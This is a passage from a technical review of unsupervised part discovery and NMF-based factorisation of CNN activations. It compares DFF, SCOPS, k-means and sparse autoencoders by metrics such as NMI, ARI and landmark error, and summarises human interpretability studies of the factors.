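Within a year, DFF had become a baseline for methods designed specifically to find parts. *SCOPS* (Hung, Jampani and colleagues, 2019) trains a separate network to divide objects into parts. Like DFF, the network must rebuild VGG-19's activations as a non-negative sum of a few directions. It must also keep each part compact, make the parts move with the object when the image is shifted or rotated, keep the directions distinct from one another, and keep the parts off the background.

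Hung and colleagues scored parts by how well they predicted landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. They rejected IoU as "not a good indicator" because a method can divide an object consistently without choosing the same parts as the annotators. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the landmarks from the centres of the parts, and measured its error on new images as a percentage of the distance between the eyes. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the error with eight parts was 31.3% for DFF and 15.0% for SCOPS. On AFLW, another collection of faces, the errors were 20.4% and 16.5%.

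When SCOPS was trained on CelebA with only the requirement to rebuild the activations, its error was 23.5%, about halfway between DFF and the full method. So roughly half of the improvement over DFF came from rules about what a part should be like, which have nothing to do with VGG-19's activations.

Landmark errors turned out to be a poor test of parts. In *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction*, Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021) scored some trivial predictors on three species from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, with errors measured relative to the size of a box around the bird.

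| Predictor | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the image | 27.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Average position of the bird's true landmarks | 20.9 | 22.4 | 19.9 |
| True position of the throat | 16.4 | 14.9 | 15.2 |
| DFF, four parts | 22.4 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
| SCOPS, four parts | 18.5 | 18.8 | 21.1 |

For two of the three species, a single point in the middle of the bird predicted the landmarks better than DFF's four parts did. The position of the throat alone predicted them better than either DFF or SCOPS for all three species. Choudhury and colleagues point out that a method could therefore score well with one good part and three random ones. A sensible part can also score badly. Hung and colleagues note that DFF and SCOPS often treat both wings of a bird as one part, whose centre lies on the body when the wings are spread.

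Xia, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Dual Representation Alignment*, report a more extreme failure of landmark error as a measure. An earlier method clustered the features of DINO, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of square patches) trained without labels. On CelebA, this method treated the face as background and divided up the clothes, yet its landmark error with eight parts was only 10.7%, lower than SCOPS's.

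### Scores that need no names

Choudhury and colleagues proposed two measures that compare the whole division of an image into parts with the annotators' division, without matching individual parts to labels. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a pixel's part tells you about its label. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how often the two divisions agree on whether a pair of pixels belongs together, corrected so that a random division scores about zero. Both reach 100 when the divisions are identical, and neither requires equal numbers of parts and labels.

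Suppose annotators label eight pixels of a motorbike, four as wheel and four as seat. A method finds the seat but splits the wheel into a top and a bottom of two pixels each. The IoU of either half with the wheel is 50. The ARI is about 70, because the method separates four pairs of pixels that the annotators put together. The NMI is 80 if we normalise by the average of the two entropies. The split lowers all three scores, IoU the most, even though no part crosses a boundary the annotators drew.

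Choudhury and colleagues compared DFF with SCOPS and their own method on CUB. When they counted only pixels on the bird, DFF scored lowest of the three, with an NMI of 32.4 and an ARI of 14.3. SCOPS scored 39.1 and 17.9, and their own method scored 46.0 and 21.0. Over the whole image, DFF scored higher than SCOPS on both NMI (25.9 against 24.4) and ARI (12.4 against 7.1).

They then tested ten classes from PASCAL-Part with four parts each. DFF's NMI ranged from 9.0 for cars to 19.1 for motorbikes, and averaged 14.8. SCOPS averaged 31.7 and their own method 39.8. Surprisingly, plain k-means clustering of the pixels on the object averaged 37.8. DFF uses NMF, which is closely related to k-means, so the 23-point gap needs an explanation.

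Most of k-means's lead over DFF probably comes from the background. K-means received only the pixels inside the object's outline, while DFF had to fit the whole photograph with its four factors and may have used one or more of them for grass or sky. Choudhury and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that DFF and SCOPS have to find the object and its parts at the same time. On CUB, where the score counted only pixels on the bird, k-means led by much less, at 34.9 against 32.4, even though it again had the outline. These results show that when DFF works on whole photographs, much of what its factors describe is not the object's parts, but they don't show that k-means divides an object better than NMF does.

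Choudhury and colleagues found that k-means clustering of features from some layers of VGG-19 sometimes grouped pixels along the borders between regions rather than pixels from the same part. Near a border, the border itself can be the most obvious pattern in the image patch that produces an activation. NMF uses the same activations, so some of its factors could also follow borders.

### Where part discovery stands now

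By October 2026, methods for finding parts had improved considerably, and DFF had dropped out of the newest comparison. Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, compare their method, Part-DINO, with a range of others. Among them is MPAE, from *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025), which learns parts by restoring images from which it has hidden some patches. These are the scores on CUB with four parts, counting the whole image:

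| Method | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| DFF (2018) | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| SCOPS (2019) | 24.4 | 7.1 |
| Choudhury and colleagues (2021) | 43.5 | 19.6 |
| Xia and colleagues (2024) | 45.2 | 19.4 |
| MPAE (2025) | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| Part-DINO (2026) | 53.9 | 23.0 |

Some of the methods use outlines of the birds. Choudhury and colleagues trained theirs with outlines drawn by annotators, and Part-DINO gets its outlines from a separate segmentation program. Many of the newer methods also use vision transformers instead of VGG, so the table does not compare NMF with other ways of analysing the same activations. With 16 parts, MPAE reaches an NMI of 79.0 and an ARI of 66.6, but its developers describe finding the parts of objects as much harder than finding whole objects.

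Part-DINO provides some evidence on why coarse heat maps score badly. Rawlekar and colleagues found that 22% of 26,459 image patches contained more than one labelled part. The closer a patch was to a border between parts, the less clearly its features belonged to either. They therefore divided each image into small regions along visible edges, averaged the DINO features within each region, and clustered the regions instead of the patches. With features from the same network, this raised the NMI on CUB with four parts from 32.8 to 53.9 and the ARI from 14.0 to 23.0. VGG's activations also mix neighbouring parts, so DFF's scores probably understate how well the network separates them.

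The user still has to choose the number of parts. Rawlekar and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and call it a common assumption in the field. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which discovers parts to explain the decisions of vision transformers, fixes in advance how many coarse parts an object has and how many finer parts each contains. During training, it also encourages every part to be present and each coarse part to be divided evenly, so that no single finer part covers all of it.

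Rules like these make parts more consistent from one image to the next, and may bring them closer to the annotators' labels. But if such a method divided a wheel into two equal halves, the division could come from the rule about evenness rather than from the network. DFF's lower scores make it a worse tool for outlining parts, but because it has no rule about the size, shape or position of its factors, a match between a factor and a part is better evidence about the activations.

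## Factors that split or merge the labelled parts

An overlap score counts every disagreement between a factor and a label as an error. But some factors divide objects consistently in a different way from the annotators, and these cases need to be examined one at a time.

### The motorbike, the cat and the gymnast

Collins and colleagues factorised the motorbike photographs in PASCAL-Part with one to four factors, and gave each factor the label of every part that its mask more than half covered. These are the labels and IoU scores (in per cent) for the motorbikes, for the cats in the same dataset, and for the iCoseg gymnast:

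| Rank k | Motorbikes | Cats | Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wheel 30 | eyes, head, neck and nose 31 | whole body 43 |
| 2 | wheel 38; person 9 | torso 24; eyes, head, neck and nose 36 | torso and waist 35; arms, legs and head 20 |
| 3 | wheel 30; headlight 1; wheel 29 | eyes, head, neck and nose 32; torso 30; ears, eyes, head, neck and nose 38 | torso and waist 38; arms and head 22; legs 33 |
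| 4 | wheel 33; person 10; wheel 17; background 13 | eyes, head and nose 31; eyes, neck and nose 5; ears, eyes, head and nose 35; torso 27 | torso and waist 40; torso, arms and head 33; legs 37; background 14 |

With three factors, two of the motorbike factors are labelled "wheel" and have almost the same score. The scores don't show how the two differ, and Collins and colleagues identified the split into the top and bottom of the wheel by looking at the heat maps. They print heat maps for five motorbike photographs, four chosen as successes and one as a failure, although every class in the dataset has at least 104 photographs. They did not test the split further, for example by comparing the average vertical position of the two heat maps inside each outlined wheel, so we can't tell whether it appears in most of the photographs or only in a few.

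The cats show a similar pattern, which Collins and colleagues do not discuss. With three factors, two each cover most of the eyes, head, neck and nose, but only one also covers most of the ears, so that one probably sits higher on the head. With four factors, three cover the eyes and nose. If the same cause splits both wheels and cats' heads, it can't be specific to wheels.

Collins and colleagues don't say which photographs or which value of k produced the two factors that separate ankle from thigh. People have ordinary words for ankles and thighs, so these factors might have scored well if the annotators had outlined those parts. The top half of a wheel has no ordinary name, so a factor that picks it out is a better candidate for one of the network's own distinctions, but also for an accident of the factorisation.

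The "person" factor falls outside the motorbike. People appear in 60% of the motorbike photographs, and Collins and colleagues present the factor as evidence that DFF can find things that only some of the images contain. They write that this factor emerges at k = 4, but their scores include a person factor at k = 2 and none at k = 3.

The gymnast is the most orderly case. Her factors divide her body more finely as k rises to 3. At k = 4, the factor for the balance beam scores 14% under the label "background", but the factor for her arms and head also covers most of her torso, which it did not at k = 3.

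### Clusters that join several parts

Labels can also be finer than the groups in the activations. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) applied k-means clustering to the activations of VGG-16, separately for cars, aeroplanes, bicycles, motorbikes, buses and trains. Like DFF, the clustering did not use each position's location in the image. They rescaled the activations at every position to the same length, so the clusters depended on the mixture of channels and not on its strength. They started with as many clusters as the layer had channels, then merged similar ones, leaving between 176 clusters (for cars) and 257 (for motorbikes), which they called visual concepts.

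To find out what the clusters responded to, the researchers had annotators draw boxes around parts in about 10,000 images, using 35 kinds of part for cars and 17 for aeroplanes. A cluster detected a part if the activations there were close enough to the cluster's centre. They scored the detections by average precision, which is high when a cluster finds most instances of a part and few other things.

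Most clusters responded to one to three kinds of part, and some to four. Parts that shared a cluster often looked alike. One cluster responded to both the side and front windows of cars, and another to two parts that the annotators called "side body and ground" and "front bumper and ground". Some clusters matched the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains, and a few matched nothing obvious.

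The number of joined parts may be somewhat inflated. Wang and colleagues matched each cluster to whichever group of up to four parts gave the best score. With 35 kinds of part there are nearly 60,000 such groups, so the score of a cluster that detects one part well could rise slightly by chance when another part is added. The score fell if the cluster missed any part in its group, which limits this effect but does not remove it.

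Wang and colleagues also designed the labels to suit the clusters, defining each part as a single visual pattern. One car part, for example, was a windscreen with an oblique line running from top left to bottom right. Clusters still joined several of these parts. A car's side and front windows have different names because of their positions, but a small patch of glass and frame looks much the same in either place.

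In the same activations, several clusters often corresponded to one part. Wang and colleagues mention unpublished work in which these clusters covered different, partly overlapping regions of the part. Combining them raised the average precision by 0.25 on average. The results also depended on the layer. Between VGG-16's fourth and fifth pooling steps, the average precision of the best cluster for car wheels fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while that of the best cluster for car windscreens rose from 0.51 to 0.61. Deeper layers suit larger parts, and DFF used the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, where a wheel is small compared with the image patch that each position depends on.

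### What could split a wheel

There are at least five possible explanations for the motorbike factors, and more than one could be true. They lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The network represents the top of a wheel as a sub-part | The split remains when an experimenter replaces everything around the wheel |
| Each position also responds to its surroundings, with bodywork above the wheel and ground below | The split fades when the wheel is on a plain background |
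| The image borders give each position a trace of its height in the photograph | The split moves across the wheel when an experimenter shifts the motorbike up or down in the frame |
| The activations change gradually around the wheel, and NMF cuts the change into pieces | The heat maps fade into each other, and the cut moves with the starting values or with k |
| NMF had a factor to spare at k = 3 | More varied photographs draw the spare factor elsewhere |

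Collins and colleagues did not run these tests, so the evidence has to come from other work on CNNs.

The top of a motorbike wheel usually has a fork and a mudguard, and the bottom touches the road, so a network could treat the top and bottom as separate sub-parts. Wang and colleagues got better results by combining clusters, which suggests that activations in different regions of a part provide different information about where the part is. This fits the sub-part and surroundings explanations equally well, since each region also has different neighbours.

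The evidence for an effect of the surroundings is more direct. In VGG-19, each position in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch 252 pixels wide, wider than a 224-pixel photograph. For a wheel 64 pixels across, the patches centred on its top and bottom grid cells are only 48 pixels apart, so they largely overlap. However, some pixels in a patch matter more than others. Wang and colleagues traced the activations back to the pixels most responsible for them, and found that patches in the same cluster looked more alike within this smaller area than over the whole patch. That area would include bodywork near the top of the wheel and road near the bottom. Their cluster for "side body and ground" also shows that a group of VGG-16 activations can correspond to a place where a vehicle meets the ground. If the motorbike factors are like this, the difference between them is real, but "wheel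 below bodywork" and "wheel above road" would be better names than "top" and "bottom".

Image borders can matter because of zero padding. A filter three positions wide extends past the image when centred on an edge position, so many CNNs add a margin of zeros. Filters then respond differently at the edge than elsewhere, and each further layer can carry the difference inwards. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) tested this by training a small network to predict positions from the activations of VGG-16. For one target, a pattern centred on the image, the predictions scored 0.928 when VGG-16 used padding and 0.405 when it did not (higher scores mean a closer match). A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), found that zero padding encodes more information about absolute position than other common kinds of padding.

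These results show that a network of the VGG family contains information about position, but not that this information is strong enough to produce a factor. A small network trained to find position can use a weak signal, whereas NMF has only a few factors and fits them to reduce squared error as much as possible. Motorbikes also appear at different heights and sizes in photographs, so a factor driven by height in the frame would cut through different wheels at different levels and would tend to cover other things at the same height. The borders may contribute to the split, but they are unlikely to explain it alone.

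The rank alone can't explain why two factors are labelled "wheel". Setting k = 3 guarantees a third factor but does not determine where it falls. Two factors still have the label at k = 4, so the pair is not peculiar to one value of k. But their scores change to 33% and 17%, and Collins and colleagues do not say whether one is still above the other in the image. Wheels could get extra factors because their activations are strong. Suppose a channel is 11 at the top of a wheel and 9 at the bottom. Using the average of 10 for both leaves a squared error of 1 at each position, as much as ignoring an activation of 1 somewhere else. NMF can therefore split a strongly active region over a modest difference before it gives a factor to a weakly active one.

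### A continuous rim

The rim of a wheel curves in every direction, so a channel that responds to a particular curve is active on only one section of it. In a simple hypothetical case, four channels each have an activation of 1 at one corner of the rim (top left, top right, bottom right or bottom left), which fades to 0 a quarter of the way round. Midway between corners, two neighbouring channels each have an activation of about 0.7. Over the four corners and four midpoints, the squares of all the activations add up to 8.

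With two factors, NMF can group the top two channels and the bottom two, or the left two and the right two. Either grouping leaves a squared error of 3, which is the lowest possible with two factors, even if negative numbers are allowed. The activations change continuously around the rim and don't favour a horizontal cut over a vertical one, so the starting values would determine which cut NMF makes. If repeated runs always divided real wheels into top and bottom, something else would have to favour that cut, such as the difference between bodywork and road.

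GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) has channels of roughly this kind. Earlier researchers found a family of channels in its early layers that each respond to curves of certain orientations, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network divide the orientations more finely. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that these channels and SAE features are partial views of one continuous structure, or manifold, whose points each correspond to an orientation.

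Fel and colleagues analysed the activations with a block-sparse featurizer. Like an SAE, it rebuilds each set of activations from a few active units, but each unit is a block of several directions rather than one. A block's overall strength indicates whether a concept is present, and the mixture of directions within it indicates which variant. One block represents a rabbit's face, with the eyes and nose at different places within it. In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves of every orientation. The researchers conclude that the many SAE features are "an artifact of the featurizer", not a property of the network. By analogy, a single block could represent a wheel, with its top and bottom at different places within it.

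Fel and colleagues also drew artificial curves at every orientation and divided the block's response into waves that repeat once, twice or three times per full turn. These accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. The top and bottom arcs of a rim are half a turn apart, so the once-per-turn wave has opposite values for them, while the twice-per-turn wave has the same value for both. Most of the block's variance therefore separates the two arcs, even though the artificial curves have no bodywork above them or road below. A wheel's top and bottom would thus plausibly have different activations regardless of the surroundings, at least in an early layer. The last layer of VGG-19, where DFF found the split, may be different.

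There are two reasons for caution about the conclusion on artefacts. First, Fel and colleagues hypothesise that activations are sums of points on a few manifolds, and a method designed to find continuous structures may join things that the network keeps separate. They tested the method on synthetic data with known manifolds, where the blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each manifold and an SAE recovered about 53%. Second, channels, unlike SAE features, do not depend on the method of analysis. Each curve channel has its own weights into the next layer, so the network divides the orientations among its channels, and later layers could use some of them without the others. Fel and colleagues also studied DINOv3, a vision transformer, and SDXL, an image generator, but the curves are their evidence from a CNN.

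In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) using synthetic data and the language model Llama 3.1 8B. An ideal SAE would represent a continuous concept with one small group of features that are active together across the concept's whole range. In Llama, each feature covered only part of the range, and these parts overlapped. The days of the week lie on a loop in the activations, and different features responded most strongly to different days. A method can therefore split a continuous structure into pieces that people have names for.

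Bhalla and colleagues point out that many different sets of pieces can cover the same manifold, so SAEs trained from different starting values may produce different but equally valid features. Like NMF, their SAEs add directions with non-negative strengths, but the directions can have negative entries and there are thousands of them rather than three. When they moved the language model's activations gradually from one concept value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, its output probabilities changed smoothly. The model therefore used the continuous variation, even though no particular way of dividing it was special. Similarly, a convolutional network's later layers might use the direction of a wheel's curve without treating the top half of the wheel as a unit.

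### Whether the factors form a hierarchy

Collins and colleagues present the gymnast's body parts as a hierarchy in the network's activations, with smaller parts nested inside larger ones. This is a stronger claim than that NMF finds her limbs. But NMF is run separately for each k. At k = 3 it computes all three factors from scratch rather than dividing one of the two it found at k = 2, so the new factors need not fit inside the old ones.

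Increasing the number of parts may not simply subdivide the existing ones, and k-means shows why. Suppose six positions have the values 1 to 6. The two clusters with the smallest squared error are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while the best three are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. The cluster {3, 4} contains one position from each of the earlier clusters, so it is not a subdivision of either. If the values were instead 1, 2, 5, 6, 20 and 21, the best two clusters would be {1, 2, 5, 6} and {20, 21}, and the best three would split the first of these into {1, 2} and {5, 6}.

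Nesting is evidence of real gaps between groups of activations, because the factorisation tends to cut an evenly changing structure in different places as k changes. One could measure nesting by calculating how much of each factor's strength at k = 3 falls where a single factor at k = 2 was active. Collins and colleagues judged it by looking at the heat maps.

The scores support a hierarchy in some cases but not in others. For the Taj Mahal, one factor covers both the towers and the building at k = 2, and each has its own factor at k = 3. For the elephants, however, one factor covers the back and head at k = 3, while at k = 4 one covers the torso, back and head, and another covers the head alone. A strict hierarchy would also keep the motorbikes' person factor from k = 2, or subdivisions of it, at k = 3, but neither appears there.

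These labels are rough because a small change in a mask can move its coverage of a part above or below one half. The person factor may have missed its label at k = 3 for this reason, although the factor that might have received it was labelled "headlight" with an IoU of only 1%. One set of photographs with a plausible order is weak evidence for a general hierarchy when other sets lack that order, although the gymnast's activations may well be organised into a body, limbs, arms and legs. Dividing each factor again, as *CRAFT* does to find sub-concepts, would not settle the question, because the results would form a hierarchy by construction.

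### Factors in a chess network

The activations of a chess network, unlike photographs of motorbikes, have no obvious list of parts to compare factors with. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues applied NMF to its activations as a first step towards finding concepts without choosing them beforehand. They published the factors online in an interactive display covering a range of chess positions.

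According to ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know*, many factors looked "surprisingly interpretable", including some that showed threats from the opponent's pieces and others that showed good candidate moves. Neither threats nor candidate moves are parts of an object. A threat, for example, is a relation between pieces that may be on opposite sides of the board, so NMF can produce recognisable factors that don't correspond to anything an annotator would outline in a picture.

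McGrath and colleagues report that most of the factors from the later layers remain unexplained, and call for methods that could explain them. Their other results suggest why these factors were harder to name. They tested whether a linear formula could predict human chess concepts from each layer's activations, using concepts that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, can calculate for any position. For many concepts, the predictions improved rapidly through the early layers, then levelled off or got worse, typically after about the tenth block of layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that their concepts describe only the earlier part of the network, and that later layers either choose moves or compute something the concepts do not cover.

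An unexplained factor in a late layer could therefore correspond to a chess idea that people have no word for, a mixture of familiar ideas, or an arbitrary piece of a continuous quantity such as how well a side is doing. The lack of a name does not show which of these it is.

Chess offers a way to check factors that people have named. A program can calculate exactly which squares the opponent attacks in any position, so researchers could score a "threat" factor on thousands of boards without annotators. They could also check whether the factor better matches a similar quantity, such as which squares hold valuable pieces, since both might produce much the same heat map in the few positions a person looks at.

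The unnamed factors need a different approach, because the factors easiest to name by eye are the ones that match ideas people already have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), which looks for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack, argues that the same limitation affects people who study the program's games, since they interpret the games through what they already know about chess and this limits what they can discover.

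## What people make of the factors

Researchers usually name factors themselves after looking at a few heat maps. People who had no part in designing the method can test those names more fairly. They may see that a factor's examples belong together, agree on a name for it, or predict which new images will activate it, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Nearly everyone would call both halves of the motorbike wheel "wheel", but they couldn't predict from that name alone which half a given factor covers.

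### Reducing the same activations in three ways

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with PCA and k-means clustering as part of Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE), their method for explaining a classifier's decisions. They applied each method to the last convolutional layer, separately for each class of image. NMF describes each position by k non-negative strengths. PCA also uses k strengths, but they are measured from the average activations and may be negative. K-means gives only the cluster that the position belongs to.

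They used two measures of fidelity, which is how closely the network's predictions from the rebuilt activations match its original ones. The first is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same. The second is a relative error, calculated as the total change in the correct class's score, ignoring signs, divided by the total of the original scores. Suppose three images originally score 10, 8 and 2, and the rebuilt activations give 9, 8 and 3. The relative error is 2/20, or 10%, but if the predicted class stays the same for every image, the first measure is 100%.

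The researchers ran this test on ResNet50, a widely used classifier, for all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection and the 200 bird species in CUB, with k from 5 to 50. PCA had the best fidelity on both measures. NMF came close but fell further behind as k grew, and k-means did worst. This is unsurprising because no method with k components has a smaller squared error than PCA, while k-means is limited to k fixed reconstructions. Classifying images from activations rebuilt with 30 or more PCA or NMF components lowered accuracy by 2% to 5%, so a few dozen factors per class keep most of the information that the end of the network uses.

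High fidelity doesn't single out particular factors, though. In ResNet50, the layers after the last convolutional layer only average the activations over all positions and take a weighted sum. The score for a class is therefore

score = h₁(W₁·v) + … + hₖ(Wₖ·v) + r·v + b,

where hⱼ is factor j's average strength over the image, Wⱼ is its direction, v holds the class's weight for each channel, r is the average reconstruction error and b is a constant. Zhang and colleagues use Wⱼ·v as the factor's importance. If a factor has an average strength of 0.5 and an importance of 4, it adds 2 to the score.

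Suppose one factor covers the top of a wheel and another the bottom, with average strengths s and t and an importance of 4 each. Together they add 4s + 4t. We could replace their two directions with their sum, a "whole wheel" direction with strength (s + t)/2, and their difference, a "top minus bottom" direction with strength (s − t)/2. The rebuilt activations and the fidelity would stay the same, but the whole wheel would have an importance of 8 and the difference an importance of 0. So the classifier doesn't use the split between top and bottom, even though both original factors looked important.

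### Matching, naming and confidence

Zhang and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to find out which components people could understand. The 157 who completed the study were split into nine groups of about 17, and each group saw one method applied to one network. The networks were ResNet50 and Inception-V3, both trained on ImageNet, and a ResNet50 adapted to the birds in CUB. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

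In each trial, participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five rows of examples. Each row illustrated one component with five images of the same class, highlighted wherever the component was above half its range. Participants chose the row that matched the photograph, then described each component in one or two words. They practised on five photographs before the 15 that counted.

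The researchers converted the descriptions into GloVe vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts, and averaged the similarity between participants. These are the mean results:

| Network and images | Method | Correct matches (%) | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | NMF | 74.4 | 0.59 | 77.7 |
| | k-means | 66.3 | 0.56 | 75.6 |
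| | PCA | 37.8 | 0.52 | 78.3 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | NMF | 62.6 | 0.57 | 69.3 |
| | k-means | 44.8 | 0.53 | 75.1 |
| | PCA | 40.0 | 0.49 | 76.0 |
| ResNet50, CUB | NMF | 81.1 | 0.70 | 79.5 |
| | k-means | 78.6 | 0.70 | 75.0 |
| | PCA | 57.0 | 0.59 | 61.1 |

People matched NMF's factors far better than PCA's components in all three settings. NMF also scored higher than k-means each time, but the difference was statistically significant only for Inception-V3 (p = 0.019), and a real difference of a few points could easily go undetected with groups of about 17. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's factors are at least as interpretable as k-means's. They also write that people did better with k-means than with PCA, but their figures do not support this for Inception-V3 (p = 0.754).

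K-means also avoids subtraction, because the average of non-negative activations is non-negative. Much of NMF's advantage over PCA may therefore come from ruling out cancellation rather than from anything specific to NMF. The display may also have put PCA at a disadvantage, because the examples showed only where a component was high and left out the large negative values that a principal component can take.

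The evidence on naming is weaker. The similarity of participants' descriptions differed significantly between methods only for the bird dataset CUB, where NMF and k-means both beat PCA. Birds have beaks, wings and tails, so participants had familiar words for the parts. On ImageNet, descriptions of PCA's components reached a similarity of 0.52, even though participants matched only 38% of the components correctly. A similarity of about 0.5 may reflect little more than people looking at the same kind of animal and using words about it.

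People's confidence was a poor measure of their understanding. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA's components were as confident as those who saw NMF's factors, but were right about half as often. The methods also differed little in how satisfying, sufficient or complete people rated their explanations. These results are a reason to be wary when researchers report that a factor looks meaningful.

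The study showed factors at their clearest. The researchers computed ten components for each class, offered the five with the highest importance, and drew each photograph from the 10% of test images that most strongly activated the target. Participants could also match a highlight without recognising a part. For the two wheel factors, they would only need to notice that the highlight was always near the top of the wheel. Correct matches would then show that the split is consistent across photographs, but not what causes it.

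### Factorised directions against single channels

An alternative to factorisation is to look at individual channels. *Network Dissection* (2017) found that single channels match human labels better than random mixtures of channels do. But a single channel often responds to several unrelated patterns, which researchers attribute to superposition, the idea that a network represents more patterns than it has channels. A good factorisation might separate these patterns.

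Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs distributed representations*, tested this with 80 channels from 43 layers of ResNet50. For each channel, they took the 300 ImageNet photographs that activated it most and used the CRAFT method to apply NMF to the layer's activations for those photographs. This produced 10 directions, and they kept the one that was most often the strongest to compare with the channel.

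In each trial, the right of the screen showed nine photographs that strongly activated a channel or NMF direction, and the left showed nine that barely activated it. Participants then chose which of two further photographs belonged with those on the right, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each person did 40 trials, either all with channels or all with NMF directions. The researchers recruited 560 people through Prolific and analysed the responses of the 393 who passed the practice trials and attention checks.

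The researchers ran three versions of the experiment because participants could succeed in the first without knowing what the channel responded to. If most of the photographs on the left showed monkeys and those on the right did not, for example, participants could succeed by avoiding monkeys. In the second version, the researchers chose photographs for the left from the same object categories as those on the right, using broader categories where they couldn't find exact matches. In the third, they added synthetic images designed to activate the channel or direction.

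| Version | Participants analysed | Correct with NMF directions (%) | Correct with channels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 138 | 83.5 | 78.8 |
| Photographs with matched categories | 133 | 85.1 | 76.2 |
| Photographs and synthetic images | 122 | 80.0 | 74.1 |

People were five to nine percentage points more accurate with NMF directions than with channels. The difference was significant in all three versions, though only just in the first (p = 0.04), and it grew with depth. In the last block of layers, accuracy with channels fell sharply once the categories matched, which suggests that people had partly been relying on the kind of object shown. However, matching the categories did not significantly change the overall advantage of NMF (p = 0.13).

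DFF also factorises the activations of a deep layer, where factorisation seems to help most. But Colin and colleagues showed people whole photographs rather than heat maps, so their results concern what a factor responds to, not how it divides an object.

The way they chose the directions also limits what their results imply about DFF. They set k higher than the number of patterns they expected in a channel, so some of the ten directions would capture only noise, and a random choice might have compared a channel with one of these. Choosing the most frequent direction avoids that, but the other nine went untested. DFF displays every factor it computes, including any that capture only noise, and the wheel factors could be either patterns or noise.

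### Dimensions from a network and from people

People may find a network's factors coherent even if they would divide the same images differently. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) derived dimensions from a CNN and from people in the same way, so that they could compare the two.

The researchers used an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. They had 4.7 million such choices, covering images of 1,854 objects. They simulated the network's choices using VGG-16's second-to-last layer, which has 4,096 activations per image. For each pair of images, they computed the dot product by multiplying the two sets of activations entry by entry and adding up the results. They treated the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar and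 the third image as the odd one out.

Suppose the layer had only two activations and three images had the values (3, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2). The dot products are 6 for the first and second images, 0 for the first and third, and 2 for the second and third. The first two images are the most similar pair, so the network's choice of odd one out is the third. Mahner and colleagues generated 20 million such choices from 24,102 images of the same objects.

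They then gave every image a value on each of up to 150 dimensions and adjusted the values to predict the choices. No value could be negative, and another rule favoured values near zero, so that a few dimensions described each image. They removed dimensions that applied to hardly any objects, which left 70 for the network and 68 for people. The dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in similarity between images for the network and 83% for people.

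The method of Mahner and colleagues is related to NMF of activations, because both describe images by adding non-negative amounts of a few components. But NMF reconstructs the activations themselves, while their method reproduces only choices about which images are most alike. Rotating the network's activations, which mixes all the channels, would leave every dot product and therefore every choice unchanged, but NMF could then give quite different factors. The chosen layer also has no spatial positions, so a dimension describes a whole image and does not directly give a heat map.

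Twelve people labelled the network's dimensions by looking at grids of 30 images, with the highest-scoring images for a dimension in the top row and lower-scoring ones below. They gave each dimension up to five labels. For the human dimensions, the researchers reused labels from an earlier study. Two experts from the laboratory, who did not know which dimensions came from people, then rated each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food"), a mixture of the two, or unclear. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third person settled the rest.

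The human dimensions were mostly semantic, with only a few mixed ones. VGG-16 and four other networks had larger shares of visual and mixed dimensions. The visual bias was stronger in VGG-16's convolutional layers, the kind that DFF factorises. Raters found the nature of only 6 of VGG-16's 70 dimensions unclear, compared with 5 of the 68 human ones, although they judged the network's dimensions less interpretable overall.

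We should expect a CNN to group image regions by shape, colour or texture, even when people would separate them by meaning. A factor for the curve at the top of a wheel would fit this pattern. However, comparing CNNs with people's judgements of which objects are alike may exaggerate the difference, because people making those judgements may think about what the objects are for. Mahner and colleagues point out that people may rely more on visual properties when they simply recognise objects.

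The researchers also checked whether the labels described what the network responded to. They made heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to a dimension, generated images that scored highly on it, and altered the colour, shape or background of photographs. The results mostly agreed with the labels.

Comparing the dimensions with their human counterparts revealed errors that these checks had missed. One VGG-16 dimension appeared to represent animals, and the images that scored highest on both it and the matching human dimension did show animals. But the network's dimension had very low values for some animals and high values for some cages, mesh and natural objects. A dimension for string-like things also responded to other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved. People could have agreed to label the first dimension "animal" and still have predicted its values for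 new images poorly.

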